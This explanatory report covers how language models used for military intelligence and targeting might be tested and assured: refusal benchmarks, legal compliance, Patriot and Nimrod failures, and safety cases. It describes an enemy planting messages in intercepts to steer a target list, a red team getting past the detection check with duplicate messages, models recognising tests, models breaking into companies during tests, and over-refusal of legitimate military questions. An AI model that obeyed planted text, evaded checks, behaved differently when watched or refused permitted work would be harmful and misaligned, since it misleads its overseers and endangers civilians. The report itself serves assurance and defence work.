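Civilian safety tests often count a refusal as a success, but a soldier may have a good reason to ask how a bomb works. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, asked US Army veterans for realistic questions that a model might treat as unsafe. They put the 221 questions to 31 public models. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2 per cent of them, GPT-5.2 refused 95.2 per cent, Claude 4.5 Opus 45.1 per cent and DeepSeek R1 25.8 per cent. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and benefits if customers think ordinary ones are unsuitable.

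The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so these figures do not describe everyday military work. No model refused more than 1.7 per cent of the questions in ARMOR 2025. DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine of ARMOR's twelve categories, yet it answered more of the veterans' questions than any other public model. GPT-5.2 refused nearly all of the veterans' questions, but it was also tested in the 2026 nuclear benchmark, where refusals were rare. A headquarters therefore can't use a test with different questions from its own to infer how often its assistant will refuse.

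FitzGerald and colleagues also did not check whether the answers to these questions were correct. Their software sent a reply to a judge only if it contained a phrase such as "I can't", so a vague reply without such a phrase counted as an answer.

A partial refusal could be more dangerous than an open one because the officer may not notice it. If the target-proposal assistant leaves a report out of its summary because the report describes an attack on a hospital, the officer may never learn that the building is a hospital. Testers should therefore look for reports missing from the summary as well as for open refusals.

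### Can a benchmark test compliance with the law of armed conflict?

In an October 2025 Lawfare article, Callahan argued that tests written for military tasks could help show that an AI system complies with the law of armed conflict. US policy already requires legal reviews of new systems. Callahan thinks reviewers should use test results to judge whether a specific system does its task lawfully in a specific context.

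One of Callahan's examples is about distinction, the duty to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. An AI system watches a convoy of identical pickup trucks in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive that model. Callahan wants testers to try the system on thousands of similarly ambiguous scenes before anyone relies on it.

His other main example is about proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. In it, a system recommends a strike on a command post near a school or clinic. Testers would check whether the system also suggests a smaller weapon, a different angle of attack or a method without explosives, and whether it advises against the strike when the harm would be excessive. A human commander would still make the decision.

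Much of this is feasible. Testers can give the assistant a hundred reports that mention a clinic and count how often it warns the officer. They can also check whether it offers a less harmful option when one exists. The WARBENCH checklists show that legal experts can turn at least part of the law into questions a judge can answer. General benchmarks contain nothing similar.

The convoy is harder than Callahan suggests. If the trucks look and behave the same, the images don't contain the answer, and more testing won't help. The system should say it can't tell, so the test has to reward that response and penalise a lucky guess. The number of scenes is also less impressive than it sounds. By the rule of three, even 3,000 scenes without an error would only rule out error rates above 1 in 1,000, and only for convoys like those in the test.

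Answers about proportionality are hard to score because the law gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, and experts can disagree sharply. That disagreement is why Jensen and colleagues did not include human answers in the nuclear benchmark. If a company writes an answer key anyway, it decides how many deaths are excessive, and the buyer sees only a percentage score. A better method would be to give the same cases to a panel of commanders and military lawyers, publish the range of their answers, and investigate whenever the model's answer falls outside that range. If the panel splits evenly on a case, that case can't fairly count for or against the model.

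Even with a good answer key, a test would not cover the live feed, the officers or the consequences of a mistake. The feed might omit the clinic, and an officer could approve the first strike listed on the screen even after the assistant had offered three less harmful options. Callahan's proposal to keep testing with data from real operations would help with the feed, but someone would still have to observe the officers.

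A score also needs a pass mark, and neither Callahan nor the WARBENCH study gives one. Suppose the headquarters' assistant respects 92 per cent of legal constraints, and one in a hundred of its 65,700 entries a year raises such a constraint. It would make about 53 unlawful proposals a year, and if officers caught nine in ten, they would miss about five. The benchmark supplies only the 92 per cent, so the headquarters would have to measure for itself how often constraints arise and how often officers catch unlawful proposals. A senior official would then have to decide whether five missed proposals a year is acceptable.

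## Can military testing handle general-purpose models?

The headquarters could try to measure its officers' catch rate in an operational test, but there is no official procedure for running one on a language model. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) excludes generative AI and says it will be updated when test procedures mature. The department does not appear to have published an update, and Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, still treated the 2024 text as current in April 2026. In March 2026, the operational test office (DOT&E) wrote in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it would overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals. Courtney notes that Congress has also required the department to set up a team to develop testing procedures and performance standards for AI models.

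The exclusion leaves testers without instructions, but commanders can still use the models. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. Anyone who wants to rely only on established methods therefore has to explain which methods they mean.

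### Why conventional testing struggles

Verification needs a specification that covers what matters. Engineers can specify that the filter protecting listed sites must block any proposal within 500 metres of one. It is much harder to specify what makes a summary of four intelligence reports fair. "Include every fact that could change the officer's decision" is a sensible instruction, but nobody can check whether a summary follows it without first working out what the officer ought to decide.

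Even a narrow specification can produce an unusable system. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing gives the example of a chemical weapons detector whose developer is rewarded only for detecting attacks. Training will tend to produce a device that raises too many false alarms to be usable. General-purpose models add another problem, because people use them for tasks they weren't trained to do. The guidebook notes that ChatGPT's ability to write computer programs surprised its developers. Testers may therefore have to find out which other tasks a model can do reliably, as well as how well it does the one it was bought for.

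The inputs are open-ended too. An informant with a vocabulary of 10,000 words could write 10<sup>80</sup> different strings of twenty words, although most would be nonsense. Nobody can test every input to an ordinary program either, but an engineer can read its code to choose which inputs to test. If the filter's code treats every distance over 500 metres alike, tests at 499, 500 and 501 metres reveal more than thousands of tests at random distances. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and engineers can't tell from those numbers which reports the model will treat alike.

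Military testers often estimate a system's performance between the points they have tested. If a gun is accurate at 10, 20 and 30 kilometres, they can estimate its accuracy at 25, because its performance changes smoothly with range. They also know from physics where to expect exceptions, such as the sudden changes near the speed of sound. The guidebook warns that many machine-learning models do not behave smoothly and that no theory predicts where the sudden changes will be. Statistical test plans that fill in the gaps between tested points therefore tend to make such models look more predictable than they are. The guidebook recommends red-teaming to find the worst failures between those points, so the department's own testers don't see red-teaming as competing with their methods, at least during development.

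Varying outputs make it harder to confirm a repair. Suppose the assistant misreads a particular report one time in five, and the supplier says it has fixed the fault. One correct answer proves little, because the old version usually read the report correctly too. Testers would need 14 correct answers in a row to rule out the old failure rate with 95 per cent confidence, and that would cover only one report. The manual adds that training a model twice on the same data can produce two different models, so testers can't assume a retrained model has kept the old one's good behaviour.

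Updates cause the most practical difficulty. In a January 2026 memorandum, the defence secretary called for the department to have access to the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. Courtney reports that the services routinely take three to six months, or longer, to authorise software for their networks. A headquarters that waited for authorisation could receive a model that the developer had already replaced. Kane and Chaudhry conclude that testing a system once and then using it indefinitely no longer works for generative models.

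However, the headquarters could update less often. For example, it could keep one version for a year, test it properly, and accept missing some improvements. Frequent updates are a good reason to speed up testing, but unlike the missing specification, they are partly a purchasing decision.

### Testing that keeps up with change

Military testers had trouble with rapid change before language models arrived. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compared the department's test policies with the practices of leading companies. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly as the design changes, use digital copies of the product, and keep asking users for feedback.

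GAO found that the department required repeated cycles mainly for programmes on its software pathway, one of several official routes for buying equipment. Policies for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked the companies' practices, although they did require repeated cybersecurity tests. GAO also reviewed eight weapons programmes and found no evidence that they had adopted the practices. Officials in nearly half said they had not consulted testers when planning the purchase.

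Testers who are brought in late can end up without the data they need. Air Force officials told GAO that getting data and digital models from a contractor had in some cases taken an extra year of negotiations. A headquarters that wants a commercial developer's training data could easily face a harder negotiation, because the developer has many other customers.

GAO made 13 recommendations. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In November 2025 the defence secretary ordered an overhaul of weapons buying that included more adaptable testing and less test oversight, but this came too late for GAO to assess.

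The audit suggests that few military testers have had much practice at testing a new model every few months. It doesn't show that they couldn't cope, because it was not about AI and the headquarters would probably buy its assistant through the software pathway, where the test policies are best. GAO wants testing to start earlier and happen more often. It doesn't blame testing for the department's slow deliveries, and says that tests often expose problems that optimistic plans had hidden.

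Testing also has to be repeated after a system enters service, and it is uncertain whether this will happen. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a later GAO survey of ten military AI projects, in which three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The operational test office has lost staff since 2025 and can't oversee every programme. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route.

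### The Patriot shootings

Established testing methods have also failed on the conventional systems they were designed for. Patriot is an American air-defence system that uses radar to track aircraft and missiles and fires interceptors at them. By 2003, the US Army had tested it, bought it through the normal process and used it in the 1991 Gulf War.

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both men on board. The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight towards it. The crew sent the electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft should answer and got no reply. The track met all the programmed criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so the crew fired. The UK Ministry of Defence accident summary states that the crew had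 complied with the rules of engagement.

Caplin (2004), then a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry had found several contributory causes: the Tornado's identification equipment had failed, the criteria in Patriot's software were too wide, and the rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. The criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, but the board thought they should have reflected the threat from Iraq. According to FlightGlobal (2004), firing doctrine and training were also factors, and the identification equipment had seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working normally.

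In April another Patriot unit shot down an American fighter and killed its pilot. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, investigated all three. It judged Patriot a "substantial success" because the system appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, Fox News reports. But it also concluded that the systems had too much autonomy, that combat identification had performed poorly and that the military could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors, according to SpaceNews.

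The crews had prepared for very different conditions. For 12 years the Army had trained Patriot officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of their skills in tracking aircraft had declined, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days when Patriot units engaged those nine missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very low rate of mistaken identity was dangerous.

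The classification software seems to have done what its programmers intended, but they had the wrong requirement, so verification alone would not have prevented the Tornado's loss. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the task force called the weakness in identification "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it had never received a robust fix. More testing might only have produced another report of a known fault. Someone also needed the authority and willingness to keep the system from firing in that mode until engineers had fixed the fault.

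Even so, Patriot's error was easier to diagnose than a language model's would be. After the accident, investigators could identify the criteria that had classified the Tornado as a missile and explain how to narrow them. If the target-proposal assistant misidentified a family's house as a rocket store, investigators would have its output and the reports it had been given, but they might not find a rule to correct.

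### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a British maritime patrol aircraft that first flew in the 1960s. In 2006, one was lost over Afghanistan with all 14 people on board, just after refuelling in flight. Some of the fuel had most likely escaped into a compartment beside the wing and ignited on a very hot air pipe. The danger came from the design, and modifications had made it worse over the years.

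The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the aircraft, which was meant to find exactly this kind of hazard. BAE Systems and a ministry project team had prepared it between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The analysts listed a possible fire in that compartment but treated a fuel leak there as improbable, even though the fleet was recording dozens of leaks a year. When BAE Systems handed over its part of the work, about 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and about 30 per cent were unclassified.

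Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It concluded that a careful analysis would have revealed the danger and that the crew's deaths were avoidable. The aircraft had been in service for more than 30 years, which made the people involved complacent, and they treated the analysis as paperwork. A headquarters could make the same mistake with a language model by assuming that a product with a hundred million users must be safe for the headquarters' own purpose.

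The inquiry wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and have them written by people who knew the aircraft. It also called for an independent aviation safety regulator, which the ministry set up in 2010. The British board in the Patriot case likewise criticised particular rules and criteria without suggesting that informal testing would have been better.

These two cases show that formal approval can give false confidence, but not how often it does, because accidents that hazard analysis prevents are never investigated. They also weaken the argument that the long history of established methods is reason enough to rely on them alone. A red team that flew friendly aircraft towards a Patriot battery with their identification equipment off might well have exposed the danger to the Tornado. A red team of sceptical mechanics might have asked why the Nimrod's safety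 case didn't mention the leaks they kept repairing.

### Restrict the use, or accept weaker evidence?

Critics such as Khlaaf and Myers West can accept nearly all of this and still reject the substitution. They can argue that if nobody knows how to test a language model for choosing targets, armed forces should not use one for that yet. The lack of a good test does not make a worse test sufficient. MIL-STD-882E similarly requires a programme that skips a software analysis to record the gap as a High or Serious risk.

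In the January memorandum, the defence secretary asserts the opposite, that moving too slowly is riskier than deploying AI whose alignment is imperfect. This could be true of some uses. If a headquarters has 10,000 untranslated intercepts and six linguists, a warning of an attack may go unread, and a poor machine translation might save lives. But a general preference for speed can't replace comparing the risks of delay and deployment for each use.

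Kane and Chaudhry, who support wider adoption, think hasty testing also harms adoption. If nobody has identified how a model fails, its users will learn not to trust it and will work around it. Kane and Chaudhry want the department to invest in evaluation, staff and policy so that more units can use AI. On this view, a restriction that gives testers enough time could speed up useful deployment.

A restriction is only useful if someone has decided what evidence would lift it. Otherwise it may last forever, or end because a commander grows impatient. Courtney found that each service sets its own standard for sufficient evidence, including sample sizes and attack scenarios. If the Air Force certifies a model that predicts when aircraft engines need maintenance, the Navy doesn't have to accept or even read the Air Force's evidence before using the model on ship turbines. Courtney recommends a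 tiered certification scheme. The department could start by letting headquarters use language models to draft training schedules, and require much stronger evidence before allowing a model to be used for any work on target lists.

### Giving the model a smaller job

A headquarters can also change the system so that established methods can test more of it. For example, it could have the assistant answer only "yes" or "no" to whether each report mentions people living in the building, instead of asking it to propose targets. Experts could then prepare thousands of reports with known answers, and testers could count the assistant's errors. This is close to the supervised learning that the department wrote its manual for, but the manual would still exclude the assistant because the exclusion depends on the type of AI.

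Suppose 2 per cent of the 65,700 entries a year, or 1,314, include a report that mentions residents, and officers working without the model overlook one mention in ten, or about 131 a year. If the model misses only 2 per cent, it will overlook about 26, so the headquarters would be better off even if officers stopped looking for themselves. Suppose the force then moves into a district with an unfamiliar dialect, and the model's miss rate rises to 15 per cent. If officers now rely on the model, they will miss about 197 mentions a year, more than they would without it.

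A smaller task makes the answers easier to score but does not limit what people write in the reports, so an enemy can still plant a message that makes the model answer "no". Users may also expand the task again. An officer who finds the yes-or-no answers reliable might start asking the same model which house looks most suspicious, a question the tests did not cover. To prevent this, the headquarters would have to remove the free-text box, and some officers would object that it was the most useful feature.

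### Putting ordinary software around the model

Engineers can also leave the model's task unchanged and enclose the model in software that they can verify by conventional means. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a design called runtime assurance, which pairs a high-performing but unreliable model with a less capable but more dependable alternative. A decision module selects which one to use in each situation. It might check whether the input is unlike anything in the training data, whether the output is outside the usual range, or whether a tiny change to the input would alter the output. In an aircraft, a simple autopilot could take over whenever a learned controller commanded too steep a climb.

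At the headquarters, the software around the model could reject a proposal unless its coordinates were inside the assigned district, every source was in the database and dated within the past 72 hours, and no listed site was nearby. Engineers could specify each rule exactly, read the code and test the limits. The date rule would have stopped the farmhouse proposal, because the informant's report had no date.

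Suppose instead that the informant filed a new report yesterday, repeating an old rumour about fighters in the farmhouse. The report has a date and a valid source, and the coordinates are correct. The proposal passes every check even though the family is still inside. Enclosing software can prevent a harm only if trustworthy data distinguish the dangerous output from a safe one. An autopilot can measure how steeply an aircraft is climbing, but nothing in the headquarters' database shows who is in the house. Similarly, the software can check that a summary cites four reports, but not that it represents them fairly.

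The decision module also needs testing, particularly if it uses machine learning to recognise unusual inputs. The guidebook notes that runtime assurance makes the system larger and adds ways for it to fail. Testers have to show that the module detects when the model is unreliable, that it switches to the alternative in time, and that the alternative can do the job. If the alternative is a person, testers also have to consider fatigue, attention and bias.

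For the target-proposal assistant, the alternative would probably be an analyst who reads the reports without the model's help. If the software rejects a tenth of the 180 daily entries and each takes half an hour to review, the analyst has nine hours of work a day. If a change in the enemy's radio procedures makes half the entries look unusual, the work rises to 45 hours a day. The headquarters would then need several more analysts or would have to process fewer targets. Under pressure from the strike planners, it might instead relax the software's limits, which would let through the entries the software had identified as least like anything the model had seen.

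## How can these methods contribute to a military safety case?

Suppose the headquarters has its model's score on a reading test, a list of attacks that worked, a filter whose code engineers have inspected, and a record of officers' decisions over a week. None of these is enough to show that the target-proposal assistant is safe to use. A safety case requires the headquarters to explain how they fit together, which also helps others notice what is missing.

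### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes a general claim that, within its defined scope and throughout its life, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks. The headquarters would have to specify the details. The scope, for example, might be one version of the assistant, used in one district by trained officers who clear no more than sixty entries a shift.

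Nobody can test a claim that broad directly, so the writers divide it into smaller claims until a test, an inspection or a record can support each one. The argument explains why the evidence supports the smaller claims and why those add up to the larger one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that AI researchers sometimes leave the argument out. In one published example, evidence is cited for the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no reasoning connects the two.

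The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Engineers often draw them as diagrams, with lines connecting boxed claims to the evidence below. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in one such diagram notation.

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want every step of the argument to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. Suppose the headquarters shows that the model reads reports accurately and that the feed preserves dates. Both claims could be true and a planted message could still move the farmhouse to the top of the list, so they don't prove that occupied houses stay off it. The headquarters would have to add a claim that it has covered every way an occupied house could get there, and support it with evidence. That is probably the hardest claim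 in the case, and a looser argument could have left it unstated.

### Recording doubts

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason to doubt part of a safety case. Suppose testers compared 1,000 reports before and after they passed through the feed, found every date intact, and claimed that the feed preserves dates. One defeater is that the supplier has changed the feed since the test. Another is that all 1,000 reports came from the same radio unit. A third is a report that arrived this morning without a date, which refutes the claim.

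The writers record each doubt beside the claim it could undermine. They can respond with new evidence, such as a repeat of the comparison on the current feed, narrow the claim to the one radio unit, or change the system by adding a filter for undated reports. The response may raise a new doubt, such as whether the filter uses the date of retransmission instead of the date of the report. Any doubt that nobody can resolve stays in the case for the official who has to accept the risk.

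Red teams are a good source of defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim in the safety case) because a successful attack demonstrates the flaw. People who repair the equipment are another good source. For example, the mechanics who kept fixing fuel leaks on the Nimrod aircraft could have provided defeaters for its safety case.

### Proposals for AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out how an AI developer could argue that its systems won't cause a catastrophe. The developer describes the AI systems together with the software and people around them, lists unacceptable outcomes, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then assesses the risk from each part and from interactions between parts. The paper describes four kinds of argument that could support such a case.

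| Argument | What the developer has to show | Possible use at the headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting | Limited, because the headquarters wants a model that can find buildings and make a case for striking them |
| Control | Safeguards prevent the harm even if the AI or its users try to cause it | A filter keeps listed clinics off the target list, whatever the model writes |
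| Trustworthiness | The AI could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended | The model ignores instructions in intercepts, including wordings nobody has tried |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe | A second model reviews the proposals, though it may make the same mistakes |

Control arguments fit the headquarters best because they assume the model will sometimes go wrong. The proposal as a whole fits less well because Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, so the farmhouse strike would not count.

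Feakins and colleagues object that such cases concentrate on the moment of release. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because they made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing it without a crash is only part of the evidence. They want AI developers to identify hazards before training, record what they did about each, and continue until the system is retired. They also dispute a recommendation by Clymer and colleagues to review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected risk cases, and their inventors meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. Recording doubts in the safety case itself serves much the same purpose.

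Two other proposals cover more than the AI model. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby recommended trusting the AI components as little as possible and guarding them with simpler software that engineers can understand. In 2025, Habli and other colleagues proposed a safety case for the whole system that also covers ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness. Either approach would suit the headquarters better than a case about the model alone.

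The headquarters would still have trouble documenting the model's development, because the developer made those decisions. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) suggests a modular approach, in which a manufacturer builds its case on those of its suppliers. The developer could supply a module covering the model's reading accuracy and resistance to planted instructions, along with the conditions under which the results hold. The module should not claim that the model is "safe", because *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) notes that safety is meaningful mainly for a system.

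### An earlier framework by one of the critics

Heidy Khlaaf, now a leading critic of substituting these methods for domain-specific military safety testing, combined capability evaluation with hazard analysis while working at OpenAI. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) analysed Codex, an early model that wrote computer programs. Engineers normally know roughly what a system can do and how it fails before they analyse its hazards. Nobody knew this about Codex, so the team started with a capability evaluation. It showed, for example, that Codex struggled with tasks involving four or more interdependent variables.

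These results informed the probability ratings in a hazard analysis much like the one in MIL-STD-882E. One hazard was that a hostile group might use Codex to help build a weapons system. The analysts rated its severity Catastrophic and its probability Improbable, because Codex could only handle narrow, tightly specified tasks. For two other hazards, biased code and buggy code, they listed red-teaming among the ways to verify that the safeguards worked. A table showed which combinations of severity and probability were acceptable.

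The framework used each method for a limited purpose, and neither method determined how much risk was acceptable. This is consistent with Khlaaf's later position, but the 2022 analysis covered a commercial programming tool, so it doesn't show that Khlaaf would accept the same combination for choosing targets.

Some of the ratings now look doubtful. Coding models have become far more capable, so a rating that depended on Codex's weakness would not apply to a current model. The analysts anticipated this and called for continuous evaluation. They also lowered the severity of the weapons hazard by two categories on the basis of limits on the number of requests and the complexity of the code. This seems harder to justify, because such limits might delay a hostile group but would not make a finished weapon less deadly.

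### What each method can support

A capability evaluation can show that a model meets a minimum standard, for instance in reading the local dialect. It can also support a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, but that takes more work because the testers might not have tried hard enough to draw the ability out. In Clymer and colleagues' approach, a red team first works out how someone could cause the harm, then designs simpler tasks that anyone able to cause it should be able to do. The developer trains the model on those tasks, and the argument holds only if the model still fails them. The red team must also be roughly as inventive as real attackers, so this use of capability evaluation depends on red-teaming.

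Suppose the headquarters worries that the assistant could break into the database of protected sites and alter it. Testers could train a copy of the model to attack practice databases and see whether it fails. Even if it does, the headquarters would be unwise to rely on that result for long, since Claude models have broken into real companies during tests. Giving the assistant a read-only copy of the database, with no connection to the original, would support a more lasting safety claim.

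Red-teaming can identify hazards to add to the analysis and test the safeguards against them. A reproducible success is strong evidence that the failure is possible, but not of how often it will happen in use. By Kaur's formula, if the procedure reports a false success one time in twenty, a reproduced success makes the odds that the model can produce the harmful output twenty times higher.

Several weak results can support a strong claim only if they don't share a weakness. If the model recognises each test and behaves cautiously, a benchmark, a red-team campaign and a simulation could all produce the same misleading result. Kaur shows that, however many tests are run, the combined evidence can then reveal no more than the model's choice of behaviour does. The headquarters should therefore include some evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, such as an inspection of the filter's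 code.

Someone has to choose how much risk is acceptable, because none of these results determines it. Clymer and colleagues give a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe as an example of a threshold.

### How one developer's argument fared

Anthropic has published arguments of this kind about its own models, and outside reviewers have examined them. The first was a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own was very low but not negligible. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, including that the models probably don't have strong hidden capabilities and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. A military safety case needs a claim similar to the latter,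 that its list of hazards is complete enough.

A third claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Four smaller claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training these models received, and an assessment of their behaviour. Two of the four support only the conclusion that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Combining the four into "very unlikely" is reasonable if they are sufficiently independent. However, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken more than one of the four claims.

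Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument on behalf of the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

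So a conclusion can be right even though much of the argument for it is weak. That should give a military buyer little reassurance, because an argument that relies on a model's limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable. The doubt about whether the method would detect a higher risk is also serious, because a finding of low risk means little if the method would have missed a higher one.

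METR's other reviews found similar problems. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several supporting claims weak. METR would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim about the risk of models automating research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

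The headquarters couldn't take the same comfort from weeks without a reported incident, because mistaken strikes may go unreported.

The October reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a related problem in government, where a June 2026 executive order has the director of the National Security Agency both set a classified threshold for models' hacking capabilities and decide which models meet it. The article recommends independent assessment by federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money. The headquarters could ask such a centre to review its safety case, since officers who have been promised the assistant by spring are poorly placed to review it themselves.

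Some people doubt that developers should write safety cases yet. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify and that the field first needs much more published evidence. Feakins and colleagues describe a related worry, that writing a safety case encourages people to defend a conclusion instead of investigating it. Both concerns apply to the headquarters, but its task is easier in one respect, because observers can count how often officers approve a planted target, while there is no agreed way to measure whether a future model will try to seize control.

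### A safety case for one hazard

An enemy could plant a message among the intercepts that leads the assistant to move an ordinary family's house, which the filter doesn't cover, to the top of its target list. Because of this risk, the headquarters has added a check that reruns the assistant with each intercept removed in turn. If an entry drops sharply when one intercept is removed, the check marks the entry and shows the officer that intercept.

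The hazard analysis left this risk at High, and the acquisition executive agrees to accept it for six months on the condition that officers approve no more than 1 in 20 of the entries that planted messages succeed in moving. This limit is not strict, because it would allow about one mistaken approval a year if twenty planted messages succeeded in that time. The executive should have to explain why that is tolerable.

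The table shows the main claims that support the condition. All the figures are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Which evidence it can't do without |
|---|---|---|
| The check marks few enough ordinary entries for officers to investigate each one | On last month's 5,400 entries, it marked 216, or about seven a day | Evaluation on recorded reports |
| The check marks entries that a planted message has moved | It marked all 1,000 in a fixed test set, and a red team tried to evade it | **Red-teaming: without it, this step fails** |
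| Officers reject marked entries | In a week-long trial, they approved 3 of 168 | **Operational trial: without it, this step fails** |
| These results remain true in service | Weekly hidden tests and investigations of a random sample of strikes | Monitoring |

The check warns the officer when removing a message makes an entry drop down the list. In the evaluation, it flagged all 1,000 entries. A red-teamer then sent the same planted message twice. When the check removed one copy, the other kept the house at the top of the list, so the officer saw no warning. The evaluation's fixed set contained no repeated messages, so a larger version of it would have missed the problem too.

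Engineers changed the check to remove similar messages together. Testers built a new set of 1,000 cases that included repeated messages, and the check marked them all. The red team then spent two weeks trying to evade it and failed. To judge how much evidence that failure provided, the headquarters gave the team a copy with a different weakness deliberately built in, and the team found the weakness within a day.

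Next, twenty officers each reviewed sixty entries a day for a week, with no connection to the strike planners. Among the 8,400 entries, observers had hidden 168 that a planted message had moved and the check had marked. The officers approved three of these, or 1.8 per cent. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as about 4.6 per cent. The check might also miss up to 0.3 per cent of cases like those in the test set. Even if officers approved every case it missed, the total would be just under 5 per cent, so the condition is barely met. The calculation treats the officers' decisions as independent, but one careless officer could make the real uncertainty larger.

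The observers also planted 40 entries with the check switched off. The officers approved 22 of them, or 55 per cent, which is eleven times the limit. They had therefore been relying mainly on the warning to catch planted entries.

Without the operational trial, the headquarters can't support the claim that officers reject marked entries. It could cite a procedure that tells officers to investigate every warning, but that wouldn't show that they do so late in a shift. Officers might click past the warnings even if the check works perfectly.

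If the headquarters removes red-teaming, the claim that the check will mark moved entries fails. The first evaluation would still show 1,000 successes out of 1,000, and the trial would still show that officers respond to warnings. The safety case would look complete, but an enemy who sent a message twice would bypass the check, and officers would probably approve more than half of the resulting proposals.

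Once the assistant is in use, staff could hide a few test entries in the live queue each week, with separate software to keep them from reaching the strike planners. They would suspend the assistant if officers approved too many of the test entries, or if warnings jumped from seven a day to thirty. A jump might be caused by an attack or just by a change in a local radio network's routine, but either way the officers' workload would no longer match the trial's.

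The enemy might still be able to spread an instruction across several messages that don't resemble each other, so that the check never removes them together. The red team tried this and failed, but an enemy might have months to practise on the commercial version of the model. The headquarters records this risk, and the acquisition executive has to either accept it along with the rest of the risk or refuse to let the assistant use intercepts.

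The case also has to specify which updates it covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's argument that its assessment would apply to future models within a stated scope. The headquarters could similarly argue that its case covers small changes to the screen or the filter. For a new model, testers would have to repeat the evaluation and the red team would have to attack the check again. Testers might be able to reuse the officers' results, but only if the new model's summaries were no more persuasive than the old ones.

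## What testing do models receive before armed forces use them?

Nobody outside government can answer this fully, because armed forces publish little about how they test software for intelligence and targeting. They may have run tests that they didn't publish. For example, Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, reported by Bloomberg in 2024, on Maven, the US military's main targeting platform. Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. These figures cover only image recognition, not language models, but someone had clearly tested part of the system in both good and bad conditions before the public heard about it.

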